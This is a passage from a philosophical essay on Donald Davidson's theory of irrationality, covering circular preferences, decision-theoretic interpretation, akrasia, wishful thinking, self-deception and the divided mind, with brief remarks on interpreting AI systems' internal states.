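Davidson illustrates this with an experience he had at Princeton, where he lived in a row of attached houses. He came home one warm afternoon, walked in through an open door and was not surprised to find his neighbour's wife there. He was slightly surprised when she offered him a drink. He noticed that the furniture had moved and decided that his wife had rearranged it, then decided that some of it was new. He realised that he was in the house next door only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace had changed sides.

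Davidson's belief that he was at home was badly wrong, but he denied that it was irrational in itself. He had explained away each piece of evidence as it arrived and had never considered another hypothesis. He did break his own rule that strange explanations should make one look for alternatives, and in that sense he was inconsistent without knowing it. It would have been a plainer case of irrationality if he had asked himself which house he was in, admitted that the evidence favoured his neighbour's, and gone on believing he was at home.

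The same goes for Anna. Her irrationality lies in the combination of her intention to drink a second glass of wine, her judgement based on all her reasons, and the principle of continence that connects them, rather than in drinking the wine itself.

But if consistency is just one more value, a person might reject it. Davidson's father, when someone accused him of contradicting himself, would sometimes reply, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." On that view, calling such a person irrational would only express disapproval.

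### The three houses

Davidson makes this challenge harder with an example. A man wants to rent a house and has three to choose from:

| His choice | He prefers | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($1,000 a month) or medium ($800) | Large | $200 is a small difference |
| Medium ($800) or small ($600) | Medium | $200 is a small difference |
| Large ($1,000) or small ($600) | Small | $400 outweighs the extra space |

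The renter's preferences are circular. According to decision theory, he should choose a house to which he prefers no other, but there isn't one. This doesn't trouble him, because he says he will take the large house if all three are available. He prefers the small house to the large one only when the medium one is unavailable.

One could try to show that this will lose him money. Suppose he has the lease on the small house and will pay $10 for each swap he likes. He pays to move to the medium house, again to move to the large one, and a third time to return to the small one, so he ends up where he started but $30 poorer. But the argument works only if he treats each swap as a choice between two houses. If the medium house is still on the market, he will stay in the large one and keep the third $10. Davidson considered a similar argument, about bets that the renter is certain to lose, and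 thought it needed too many questionable assumptions.

A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality would also have trouble interpreting him. If he usually follows each preference in the table, the large house must have a higher value than the medium one, the medium a higher value than the small, and the small a higher value than the large. No reward function can satisfy all three conditions. The machine would have to treat at least one of his preferences as a mistake, or count "the large house when the medium one is available" as a separate option. Separating options in this way can be reasonable, but an observer who does it too freely can make any behaviour consistent.

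Davidson decided that he should never have tried to get the renter to admit that the renter ought to accept decision theory. He thought everyone already subscribes to its principles, whether they know it or not, and anyone who breaks them is breaking their own principles. He said the same of basic logic, the rule that we should weigh all our evidence, and the principle of continence. He then withdrew the word "subscribes" as misleading, because nobody can choose whether to adopt these norms. He held that a creature that can choose anything already largely conforms to them.

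Davidson also denied that there is a definite list of such norms. We can make sense of many kinds of oddity against different backgrounds, and he did not claim to have drawn the line correctly in each of his examples. The more irrational we take someone to be, the less clear it is what any of her attitudes are.

That admission weakens Davidson's verdict on the renter. Holism shows that a thinker must respect many rational connections, but not that avoiding circular preferences is one of them. We understand what the renter wants in each pairing, and why. Davidson could reply that we understand him only because so much else about him makes sense. He likes space, dislikes paying for it and knows which number is larger. This is a good reply to the claim that the renter shows we can do without rational norms, but it doesn't establish that he is irrational by his own standards.

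The lack of a list matters differently for Anna. Davidson agreed with Aristotle that nobody could be habitually akratic, since akrasia is a departure from a norm that akratic people share. But the norm covers everything a person does intentionally. Anna could drink more than she thinks best at every dinner for years, as long as she mostly does what she judges best when she works, shops and crosses the road. So charity gives the guest no reason to assume that her mistakes about wine are rare.

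### Belief, desire and meaning from preferences

Davidson later tried to show how an interpreter could, in principle, recover all three unknowns at once. In his unified theory, the interpreter's basic evidence is that a person prefers one sentence to be true rather than another. The guest might be able to detect this preference in Anna before he knows what either sentence means.

To get from preferences to beliefs, Davidson used a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each of them. An empty truth, such as "either it will rain or it won't", changes nothing, so it has a desirability of 0. If des stands for desirability and prob for the person's degree of belief, then for any sentence *s*:

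$$\text{prob}(s) \times \text{des}(s) + \text{prob}(\text{not-}s) \times \text{des}(\text{not-}s) = 0$$

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, we can solve for the first:

$$\text{prob}(s) = \frac{1}{1 - \text{des}(s)/\text{des}(\text{not-}s)}$$

Suppose Anna assigns a value of 3 to the sentence "There is a taxi waiting for me" being true, and −1 to its being false. Then she gives it a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Roughly speaking, she doesn't expect a taxi, so learning that one is waiting would please her a lot, while learning that none is would disappoint her only a little.

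The interpretation then proceeds in stages:

1. The guest looks for the word or construction by which Anna says "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke, and it can do the work of "not", "and" and "or". He finds it by a pattern in her preferences: if a sentence is more welcome than an empty truth, its negation can't be. Davidson argued that, given enough sentences, only one interpretation of the construction fits the whole pattern.
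2. Knowing which sentences are negations and combinations of others, he uses Jeffrey's theory to work out how desirable and how probable Anna finds each sentence. He still doesn't know what the sentences are about.
3. He watches which events change her degrees of belief. If her confidence in a sentence rises whenever the coffee is ready, he supposes that this is what it means.
4. For sentences about things that nobody can simply see, he looks at what Anna counts as evidence for them.

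Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could identify a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, without knowing any of them in advance, as long as the person's preferences had a rational structure. He did not think people really understand each other this way.

### Can preferences settle what someone believes?

Some philosophers have hoped to use arguments like this to show that there is nothing more to a person's mind than physical facts. This would follow if physical facts about behaviour fixed her preferences, and her preferences fixed her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing decision theory can support this argument. Each theory relies on a representation theorem, which is a proof that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, some assignment of probabilities and values reproduces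 them. They find that every such theorem leaves beliefs unsettled, demands too much of ordinary people, or uses information that the interpreter can't get.

Jeffrey's theory leaves beliefs unsettled. Here are two interpretations of what Anna thinks about tomorrow's early meeting:

| What may happen | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
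| The meeting is off | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| It goes ahead as planned | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| It starts even earlier | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

In every row, probability multiplied by desirability is the same on both interpretations, so both imply the same preferences for Anna between these possibilities and between any combinations of them. But on the first interpretation she thinks the meeting is more likely to go ahead as planned than to be off, and on the second she thinks the reverse. She also dreads an earlier start much more on the second. The guest could therefore know all these preferences, and find them perfectly rational, without knowing which interpretation is correct.

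Davidson compared this general kind of indeterminacy to measuring weight in grams or ounces. The comparison doesn't fit here, because two people who disagree about which outcome is more likely are not using different units.

Other theories remove the ambiguity, but only by assuming more about the person's attitudes. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory gives each person a single set of probabilities, but it requires her to have preferences about acts that produce the same result whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that one such act would have to turn out the same whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. Nobody can perform an act like that, and few people have a view about it. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which of two things the person is more confident of, but these are part of what the interpreter was trying to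 find out. Richard Bradley's theory adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice between actual dinners would reveal this preference.

These objections are strong against the view that rational preferences are enough to determine beliefs and desires. They are much weaker against the claim that some rationality is necessary for having beliefs and desires, which is all that the argument from holism requires. Davidson could tolerate more indeterminacy than Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow, since they assume that there is a fact about which interpretation is correct. But the difference between −2 and −4 matters to an observer who wants to know what Anna values, and her preferences alone would not reveal it even if she were perfectly consistent.

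### Systematic mistakes

Some of people's inconsistencies are regular. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* describes experiments with pairs of bets in which one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. The proposed explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets, so the prize influences them less.

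Suppose a man prices the big-prize bet at $5 and the safer bet at $4, but chooses the safer bet. If the prices show what the bets are worth to him, his preferences form a circle, as the renter's did. He prefers the safer bet to the big-prize bet, values the big-prize bet at $5, prefers $5 to $4, and values the safer bet at only $4. His prices and his choice can't all express one stable scale of value.

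People plainly have beliefs and desires even though they regularly break the norms of rationality, but this does not show that Davidson was wrong. The researchers could recognise a reversal only because they took a great deal of rationality for granted. They assumed that their subjects understood the instructions, wanted more money rather than less, and used a higher price to mean that a bet was worth more to them. Without those assumptions, the researchers would have had only marks on paper, which they could not have called inconsistent.

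The evidence counts against treating all of expected-value theory as a condition of having a mind. Davidson can accept this, since he never gave a fixed list of norms. But he could then drop any norm that people turn out to break, until charity required only that a person be intelligible in some way. He admitted that whether people generally follow the most basic norms is not an empirical question. So an interpreter can use his principle to conclude that most of what he attributes to Anna must make sense, but not to work out which of her choices are the exceptions. Value learning has the same problem when it takes charity as a premise.

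Grandy's version gives a little more guidance. An interpreter who knows he would overprice the big-prize bet himself can expect others to do so, and needn't invent a strange desire to explain it. But he is then assuming that the other person resembles him, which is a premise about human psychology that goes beyond rationality.

### Looking inside

The guest at dinner has only Anna's behaviour and its circumstances to go on. The American philosopher David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave his interpreter much more evidence. He imagined that we know every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what happens in his brain, and have to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what he means by his words.

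Lewis still needed principles to get from the physical facts to the attitudes. His interpreter assumes that Karl tends to do what serves his desires given his beliefs, and that his beliefs are reasonable given his evidence. If several interpretations satisfied all the principles but differed slightly, Lewis thought that Karl's attitudes might really be unsettled to that extent, like the confused desires of a compulsive thief. If they differed more seriously, he expected that we had not yet found all the principles.

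Nobody has that much information about a human being, but researchers can come much closer with a computer program. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI systems, in which the interpreter works out a system's attitudes from its structure, internal activity, history and relevant facts about its surroundings. He uses "attitudes" broadly, to include the goals and models of systems that may have no minds. He imagines a "thought log" for a chess program that might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

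Researchers have done parts of this. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, whose internal activity showed researchers whether a black piece was on a particular square. When they changed the activity to match a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is better evidence than a correlation alone because it shows that the network uses the information. But the technique finds states that resemble beliefs, and Chalmers notes that it doesn't obviously extend to goals, which someone interested in values most needs to find.

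Information about a system's internal states can rule out interpretations that behaviour leaves open, since two systems may act alike for different internal reasons. But interpreters still need rational norms. To call one internal state a goal and another a belief, a researcher has to say what each does, and Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. An interpreter with a complete record of Anna's brain would need such norms too. If a brain state never inclined her to put down her glass and played no part in her reasoning about the evening, the interpreter would have little reason to identify it as her judgement that she should stop drinking.

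## Why does explaining an irrational act threaten to make it rational?

Suppose the other guest is now sure that Anna judged she should stop at one drink, was free to stop, and held out her glass anyway. He wants to know why she did it. Davidson thought this question was harder than it looks, and set out the difficulty in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, a 1982 essay that grew out of a lecture he gave to British psychoanalysts.

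### Failing by one's own standards

Many acts that people call irrational are easy to explain. If a climber tries to climb Everest without oxygen after finding out all she can, thinking about everything she cares about and acting on her conclusions, her reasons explain the attempt, even though some would call it irrational given the danger and discomfort. Trying to square the circle is also sensible if you don't know it's impossible. An observer may disagree with these people, or know something they don't, but he can see why they act as they do.

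Davidson's puzzle is about people who fail by their own standards. He called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", since only a creature that has reasons can be irrational. Summers (2017), in *Explaining Irrational Actions*, similarly distinguishes bad decisions from irrational ones. He doesn't enjoy Russian novels, so it would be a bad decision to take only *War and Peace* on holiday. It would be irrational to take only an edition in Russian, which he can't read, when he wants a book to read.

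Cases like this are puzzling because even an irrational act, if intentional, is done for a reason. The guest can't recognise Anna's movement as an act without finding something in it that looked worthwhile to her, so he has to find her partly reasonable before he can find her irrational.

### The Plato Principle and the Medea Principle

Davidson described two extreme ways of dealing with this. The first, which he called the "Plato Principle", is the doctrine that no intentional act can be internally irrational. Socrates holds this view in the *Protagoras*. If he is right, there are no akratic acts to explain. Davidson thought that akratic acts plainly occur, but that any better account must keep part of the principle, because an act the agent had no reason to do would not be intentional.

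At the opposite extreme, the "Medea Principle" says that people can act against their better judgement, but only when an alien force overwhelms their will. Medea begs her own hand not to murder her children, but her passion for revenge moves it anyway. Davidson observed that moralists like this view because it suggests that we need only more resolve to overcome temptation. But it implies that Medea does not act intentionally. Her passion is a reason of a sort, but it isn't hers, and from her point of view it is as if somebody else had moved her. We could blame her for not resisting hard enough, but not for killing her children.

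Aristotle's explanation is that the agent temporarily loses awareness of something he knows. If Anna had momentarily forgotten her early start when the bottle came round, that would explain why she accepted, but she would not have been aware of acting against her judgement.

Davidson granted that people sometimes forget in this way or are overwhelmed by passion, but he denied that either happens in the standard case of akrasia. People can usually consider the arguments for and against an act together, without becoming paralysed or putting any of them out of mind. The puzzle is how someone can do this, reach a verdict and then act against it.

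### The man who went back for the branch

Davidson took his main example from one of Freud's case histories. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch. He thinks it may endanger other people, so he picks it up and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, where someone could still walk into it. He gets off, returns to the park and puts the branch back on the path.

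This behaviour is odd, but so far it isn't irrational, because at each step the man wants to remove a danger and believes that what he is doing will remove it. Davidson then changes the story so that the man also considers the time and trouble of going back, judges that they outweigh the danger, and goes back anyway.

We still know that he returned to the park to make the path safe, but we don't know why he didn't stay on the tram when he thought staying was better.

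Davidson's answer depends on the principle of continence, that a person ought to do what he judges best given all his reasons. The man's verdict is conditional on his reasons, so going back doesn't contradict it. He is inconsistent only because he also accepts the principle. If he didn't, we could say that he wanted to do what he judged best but wanted something else more. His behaviour might seem irrational to us, but it wouldn't conflict with any principle of his own.

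In this essay Davidson writes as if someone could lack the principle, but by 1985 he held that every thinking creature shares it. Amen notes the difference in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* and prefers the later view because it fits better with the rest of Davidson's work.

The man's desire to move the branch affects him twice:

1. While he is deliberating, it counts in favour of going back. He takes it into account and decides that his reasons for staying on the tram are stronger.
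2. After he has reached this verdict, the same desire makes him ignore his principle of acting on such verdicts.

He becomes irrational at the second step. Davidson admitted that the desire gives the man a motive to ignore his principle, since he can't get what he wants otherwise. But having a reason to ignore a principle doesn't show that the principle is wrong. A driver who is late for a train has a reason to go through a red light, but his being late doesn't count against the rule that drivers should stop. An agent has even less excuse for ignoring the principle of continence, because it applies only after he has weighed all his reasons. The man has already considered the danger of the branch, so it can't also give him a reason to ignore his judgement.

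Anna's desire for the wine has the same double role. She had already weighed it when she made her judgement, and it then moved her to ignore that judgement.

### Mental causes that are not reasons

Davidson thought wishful thinking showed the same pattern more simply. A young man wishes he had a well-turned calf, and the wish makes him believe that he has one. He has a good reason for *wanting* to believe this, because the belief gives him pleasure. But his pleasure is not evidence about the shape of his leg. The mistake is easy to miss because "a reason for believing" can mean either a reason for wanting to hold a belief or evidence that the belief is true.

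The distinction also helps with the argument that irrational beliefs are sometimes good for us. The philosopher Marcia Baron, in a 1988 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that self-deception can make it easier to live with things we can't change. If so, we may have good practical reasons for wanting some false beliefs, but those reasons are not evidence for them.

In an ordinary explanation by reasons, a mental state causes an act or attitude and also gives the person a reason for it. In wishful thinking, a desire causes a belief but gives no reason to think the belief true. Davidson concluded that many common kinds of irrationality involve a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

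The cause has to be mental, meaning that it has content. If a passing bird makes someone believe that an aeroplane is flying by, he is wrong but not necessarily irrational, because a bird has no content that could support the belief or fail to support it. Conversely, a reason can fail to cause what it should, as when someone learns a fact that ought to change his plans but leaves them unchanged.

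The formula fits wishful thinking better than it fits the man with the branch. His desire to make the path safe causes him to go back and is also a reason for going back. In a passage that Amen quotes, the philosopher John Heil objected to Davidson that a desire to do something remains a reason to do it even when one judges it best not to. The formula does fit another effect of the man's desire, which also causes him to disregard his own judgement without giving him a reason to disregard it.

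In *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, Gozzano (1999) gives the example of a friend telling him in a restaurant that sparkling water is safer than still in Italy, because the carbon dioxide kills bacteria. He agrees but takes the still water, because he is impatient to drink and that bottle is closer. Gozzano says that his impatience caused his choice but was not a reason for it. However, it seems to be some reason to take the nearer bottle, though not a reason to think that still water is the better choice overall.

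A mental cause that isn't a reason is also not enough to make someone irrational. Davidson pointed out that he might remember a name by humming a tune. The tune is not a reason for anything, but remembering the name isn't irrational. Alfred Mele objected with a similar case, in which someone uses an acronym to memorise the seven hills of Rome for a test. Gozzano replies that Davidson makes such causes necessary for irrationality but not sufficient. Even this is a little stronger than Davidson's claim, which was only that many common examples of irrationality involve such causes and that perhaps all cases of inner inconsistency do.

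### How can such a cause explain anything?

Davidson thought he had now solved one paradox, since the man with the branch has a reason for what he does and is still irrational. But a harder one remained. We normally explain an attitude by giving the person's reason for it, so it isn't clear how a mental cause that is *not* a reason can explain anything.

Davidson held that mental events are also physical events, so we can describe the man's desire in mental terms or as an event in his brain. He had no general objection to physical descriptions, and he thought physical causes help to explain perception and memory. But a brain event described only in physical terms is neither a good reason nor a bad one, and it can't conflict with a verdict. If we described the desire only this way, we would be treating it as a blind force, as the Medea Principle does, and would no longer be explaining anything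 irrational.

Alternatively, we can describe the cause mentally, as a desire that nobody should trip. Now it has a content and could be a reason. But the only clear way we have of explaining one mental state by another is to show that the first is a reason for the second. If the desire really is a reason for what it causes, the effect is not irrational. If it isn't, we seem to have no explanation of the kind that suits mental states. (Davidson's way out was to divide the mind into parts that can affect each other without giving reasons.)

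Summers reaches much the same dilemma from everyday cases. He asks himself why he ate a dessert large enough for four people. If he answers that it tasted good, the act sounds like an ordinary bad decision, or even a good one with some unpleasant consequences. If he answers that his brain's control systems failed to restrain his craving, he explains why his body moved but leaves out his reasons. He compares this to a machine raising him into a sitting position while he is unconscious, when nothing he wants or believes explains why he sits up.

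Neuroscience doesn't obviously help. Summers discusses Timothy Schroeder's proposal that addictive drugs alter the brain's dopamine system, so that a person responds to a drug as if it were more rewarding than he believes it is. On one reading, the change gives the addict new reasons, such as avoiding a painful withdrawal. Taking the drug may then be a bad decision, like accepting a medicine with serious side effects, but it isn't clearly irrational. On the other reading, the change makes him take the drug whatever he thinks or wants, so it bypasses his reasons as the machine does. Summers suspects the problem may be insurmountable, at least for compulsive behaviour.

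### Concealed rationality and mere incoherence

Near the end of his essay, Davidson states a more general paradox that he says no theory can entirely escape. If we explain irrationality too well, "we turn it into a concealed form of rationality". But if we are too quick to call people incoherent, we take away the background of rational thought that we need to diagnose irrationality.

The first horn is *concealed rationality*. The guest may keep looking for reasons until he finds some that make Anna's second drink sensible. He might suppose, for example, that she secretly thought offending her host would be worse than a bad morning. Her act now makes sense to him, but only because he has stopped believing that she judged it better to decline.

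The second horn is *mere incoherence*, where the guest may give up and say that Anna's attitudes don't fit together. He can say this about one drink and still understand her. But if he says it about most of what she does, he loses his grounds for saying that she judged anything, because he identified her judgements by how they fit with the rest of her thinking.

If he treats her act as secretly rational, he will conclude that she valued the second drink more than stopping, and will have to discount her own judgement. If he treats it as merely incoherent, he will be unable to say what she values.

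An example in Zheng's *How Genuine is the Paradox of Irrationality?* shows how strongly we lean towards the first horn. Someone who knows basic arithmetic writes "2×2=3" on a board. He insists that he is doing mathematics, that the symbols have their usual meanings and that he knows the answer is wrong. We find it hard to believe that anyone could do this freely and knowingly for no further reason, so we look for a motive, such as wanting to confuse some children. Given that motive, the act may be quite rational. But Zheng adds that the man may himself think he has better reasons not to mislead the children. If he does, and writes the equation anyway, he is still irrational. So a hidden motive doesn't always remove the irrationality, because the person may have judged that the motive wasn't good enough.

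### Does explaining a lapse justify it?

Zheng also asks what it could mean to explain something "too well". Complaining that we have made too much sense of people is strange if making sense of them was our aim. We can understand why a smoker failed to give up despite his resolution and still think he was irrational. A phenomenon also isn't paradoxical just because nobody has explained it yet, since scientists often live with unexplained phenomena for a long time.

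To answer this, we need to distinguish several kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that justify an act from reasons that motivate the agent, which are the ones she takes to favour it. It also recognises reasons that explain an act without justifying it or motivating the agent. Suppose Anna had slept badly and found the second glass of wine harder than usual to resist. Her tiredness might explain why she accepted it, but she did not accept it *because* she thought that tired people should have a second drink.

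We can therefore explain an irrational act without turning it into concealed rationality. If the guest says that Anna accepted because she likes wine, he shows what attracted her without saying that she thought it a good enough reason. Her act becomes rational by her own standards only if he adds that, when she accepted, she judged her reasons for accepting to be stronger than her reasons for refusing.

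This also suggests a reply to Summers. His explanation that the dessert tasted good makes eating it merely a bad decision only if the eater thought at the time that the taste was worth it. If the eater thought it wasn't, the explanation is true and the act is still irrational. The brain's reward system could then explain why the taste moved him more than he thought it should. Summers allows that one act can have several true explanations, and his dilemma comes from asking which is best. But the question of why the eater ate the dessert can have a different answer from the question of why his judgement didn't stop him. Summers hints at something similar when he suggests that an action might be more than a reflex but less than a choice.

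Davidson could object that a fact about the reward system, described physically, doesn't explain the act's irrationality. That is true, but it may not have to. If someone adds up a bill wrongly because she is tired, the rules of arithmetic make her answer wrong and her tiredness explains the mistake. We don't expect the tiredness itself to conflict with arithmetic. Similarly, Anna's act is irrational because it conflicts with her verdict and the principle of continence, and something else might explain why these failed to guide her. Her desire for the wine is still part of the explanation, since without it she would not have acted intentionally, but it gave her no reason to reject her verdict. So Davidson was right that reasons alone can't explain an akratic act *as* akratic, though this looks more like a limit on one kind of explanation than a paradox.

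Heil thinks little more is needed. Like Mele, he holds that a desire can move people more than their own ranking of it warrants, as when someone insults a man called Wayne against their better judgement. Amen objects that this only describes akrasia. On Davidson's theory, an intention is an unconditional judgement, so anyone who intends to insult Wayne judges that insulting him is better. This judgement contradicts what the principle of continence requires of the person, and Heil has not said how a single mind can hold both.

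The objection is strong if intentions are judgements of this kind. The cases of the two equally good bookshops and the tram driver with failed brakes give us reason to doubt that they are. If someone can intend an act without judging it better than the alternatives, the man who insults Wayne breaks his principle but does not hold contradictory judgements. We would still want to know why his desire was so strong, but that is a question for psychology.

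Sometimes, though, an explanation shows that an apparent lapse was sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that acting against one's better judgement can be more rational than following it. People have limited time and attention, and they can be mistaken about what they have most reason to do. If Anna had overlooked something important when she decided to stop at one drink, accepting another might have served her aims better. McIntyre did not call such acts rational outright, because the person still breaks the principle of continence. So the guest shouldn't rule out a hidden reason in advance, but he needs more evidence that it moved Anna than the fact that it would make her act sensible.

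### How much incoherence can an interpreter allow?

The second horn depends on holism, and Davidson said it was a matter of degree, though he also thought that some single attributions go too far. On Amen's account of Davidson's view, we might say that someone believes *p* and also believes *not-p* without putting the two together, but if we say she believes the contradiction "*p* and *not-p*", we have probably misinterpreted her.

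John Campbell has argued that there is no such limit. In his view, any psychological state could in principle cause any other, however irrational the connection, so rationality can't be part of what makes something a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his examples are isolated cases that start by telling us what somebody believes, whereas Davidson's argument was about how we could know what they believe, which requires us to find them mostly rational. This reply defends the second horn against examples like Campbell's. It also shows that the second horn gives us little reason to doubt the diagnosis of a single akratic act, since the guest can call Anna's second drink irrational because he finds the rest of her evening intelligible.

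Social scientists have a more practical worry. They sometimes have good evidence that people reason badly in regular ways, and Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, notes that common versions of charity seem to undermine even these findings. He proposes that interpreters need charity only early on, when they are making a rough first translation. After that, they should attribute beliefs and practices they can explain, rational or not. Henderson treats charity as a special case of this rule, because at the start we have little to go on except the assumption that people are reasonable.

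Henderson's proposal gives a sensible meaning to Davidson's warning about assigning incoherence "too glibly". The guest would be glib if he called Anna incoherent merely because he couldn't work her out, but not if he knew that tired people often give in to offers they had meant to refuse. He would still have to interpret most of what she said and did as reasonable to find out what she had meant to do, so Henderson's rule reduces the interpreter's reliance on charity but doesn't eliminate it.

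Zheng thinks the paradox comes from a tension between describing people and evaluating them. Words such as "belief", "desire" and "will" overlap so much that an interpreter usually has some freedom to either rationalise puzzling behaviour or dismiss it. But how rational a person is seems to be a fact about her, and it would be odd if it depended on how someone else chose to interpret her.

Gozzano accepts something close to this odd conclusion. He writes mainly about self-deception, using the example of Carlos, who has bought one lottery ticket and runs up debts because, he says, he will soon be rich. We attribute to Carlos the ordinary belief that he will probably lose, but Gozzano holds that this belief belongs to our model of a rational Carlos and has no effect on what the real Carlos does. On this view, the conflict is between Carlos and the model, so a person who lived entirely alone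 could not be irrational.

This may be plausible for Carlos, who shows no sign of knowing better, but it doesn't fit Anna. She judged for herself that she should stop, and that judgement may make her hesitate before she holds out her glass or annoy her on the way home. Davidson's typical akratic knows what he is doing, knows it is not for the best and admits he is being irrational. Anna could know all this about herself even if she were drinking alone.

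## Does dividing the mind resolve the paradox?

Davidson still had to say how a desire can explain something without being a reason for it. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he pointed out that this often happens between two people. Suppose he wants you to come into his garden, so he grows a beautiful flower there. You crave a closer look and walk in. His wish caused your craving and your act, but it was not your reason for either, and you may not have known about it. This isn't puzzling, because the wish and the craving are in different minds.

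He suggested that the same thing can happen within one mind, provided that the mind has parts that are to some extent independent.

### How the division works

On this account, Anna has two structures of attitudes when the host comes round with the bottle. One contains her judgement that she should decline and her reasons for it. The other contains her intention to accept and her reasons for that, such as her liking for wine and her belief that the bottle holds some. An observer can make sense of each structure in the ordinary way, but something in one causes something in the other without being a reason for it, as the gardener's wish affected the visitor.

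Davidson put several conditions on these parts:

- Each part must be more consistent than the whole mind. Otherwise it would be too unlike a separate person for the comparison with the garden to help.
- The parts overlap. Anna's belief that the bottle holds wine can belong to both.
- A boundary lies wherever reason relations break down, so that one mental state causes another without supporting it.
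- No part has to be a little agent. The thoughts and feelings in it are the person's own, and they combine to produce effects much as they do in any intentional act.

Anna could judge that declining was better, all things considered, only by weighing her liking for wine against her early start. That liking must therefore belong both to the part of her mind that contains her judgement and to the part that contains her intention, so this division differs from the old picture of Reason fighting Passion.

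Davidson took the outline of this account from Freud, but he said nothing about how many parts a mind has, where they come from or how long they last. He also didn't think any of them had to be unconscious. In a later essay, he said he meant "a single mind not wholly integrated" rather than two minds acting independently.

### The man who thinks he is and is not bald

Self-deception is harder to describe than akrasia, because a self-deceived person seems to believe a contradiction. Davidson discussed the problem in a 1986 essay, *Deception and Division*, using four statements about a man called D:

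1. D believes he is bald.
2. D believes he isn't bald.
3. D believes he is both bald and not bald.
4. D doesn't believe he is bald.

Suppose D believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not bald. We can't infer from the second belief that he does not believe he is bald, because we would then contradict ourselves in describing his confusion. Davidson also rejected combining the two into a single belief that D is bald and not bald, because nothing D said or did could be good enough evidence for it. If D announced "I am bald and I'm not", we would look for another meaning, perhaps that his hair is thinning.

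Davidson held that someone can believe *p* and believe *not-p*, but can't believe "*p* and *not-p*". When two beliefs obviously conflict, a person can't put them together without losing at least one, so Davidson supposed that a boundary keeps them apart.

People are seldom certain of both sides of a contradiction, and Davidson thought milder conflicts were more common. Suppose D's evidence makes him 70% confident that he is bald. This upsets him, so he chooses flattering mirrors and lighting until he is also 60% confident that he isn't. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, so D is inconsistent even though he isn't certain of either claim.

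### How Carlos deceives himself

Davidson's main example is a man called Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. (Gozzano gave the same name to his lottery player.) Carlos has failed twice before, and his instructor has been discouraging. On the other hand, he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He recognises that the evidence as a whole points to failure. He might then deceive himself like this:

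1. He finds it painful to believe that he will fail.
2. Other things being equal, it is better to avoid pain, so it would be better not to believe this.
3. He has to take the test, so it would be better to believe that he will pass.
4. He dwells on the encouraging evidence and pushes the rest into the background until he does believe it.
5. He remains aware that his evidence favours failure, and this awareness keeps him making the effort.

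The first three steps are reasonable. Even deliberately acquiring a belief need not be irrational, since Carlos might find good new evidence or forget the old. He is irrational because he believes he will pass while recognising that his evidence, taken as a whole, favours failure. Davidson called this "weakness of the warrant". It breaks the requirement of total evidence (believe what all your evidence best supports), much as akrasia breaks the principle of continence.

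In self-deception, the person causes his own weakness of the warrant. He must act intending to produce the new belief, and his motive must come from the belief or evidence that he wants to escape. This is not quite lying to oneself, because a liar intends both to misrepresent what he believes and to hide that intention from his listener. Carlos can hardly intend to hide such an intention from himself while acting on it.

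In Davidson's view, the irrational step is the one that creates the boundary. Carlos wants to avoid the conclusion that the requirement of total evidence would lead him to. This desire isolates the requirement from the rest of his mind but gives him no reason to neglect the requirement. In the extreme case, his belief that he will fail is also isolated behind the boundary, where it can still affect what he thinks and does.

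### Inconsistency at one time and over time

An inconsistency is *synchronic* if all the attitudes and principles that create it are present and active in the person at the same moment, and *diachronic* if they belong to different times. If Anna judges at eight o'clock that one drink is best and at nine that two are, her inconsistency is only diachronic. If she still judges that one is best as she holds out her glass for the second, it is synchronic. Davidson thought that only synchronic inconsistency was deeply puzzling.

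He gave an example of how people can mislead themselves without holding inconsistent beliefs at the same time. To avoid an unpleasant meeting a year away, someone might write the wrong date in his diary and rely on his bad memory. If the plan works, he will believe something that he once knew to be false.

David Pears and Kent Bach thought self-deception was more like this. Pears held that self-deceivers must forget, or hide from themselves, how they came to believe what they do. Bach held that they can't really go on believing that the contrary evidence is weighty. Davidson agreed that some people end up in such a comfortable state, but he thought Carlos probably wouldn't, because his memory would keep threatening his new belief. He also admitted that the disagreement might partly be about which states to call self-deception.

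Gozzano doubts that two opposed attitudes can both be active. If they were equally strong, he argues, the person would be unable to act, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. If one is stronger, he asks what reason we have to think the weaker one exists. But a weaker attitude can still affect what a person does. Carlos, for example, might tell everyone that he is sure to pass but quietly book two more lessons.

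### Are the parts small people?

Sartre objected to Freud that if acts and intentions belong to parts of the mind, it no longer makes sense to hold the person responsible for them. If a part of Anna took the second drink, for example, Anna might reasonably deny responsibility for it. The philosopher Irving Thalberg complained that in theories like Freud's, one segment of the mind sometimes even protects itself from its own thoughts.

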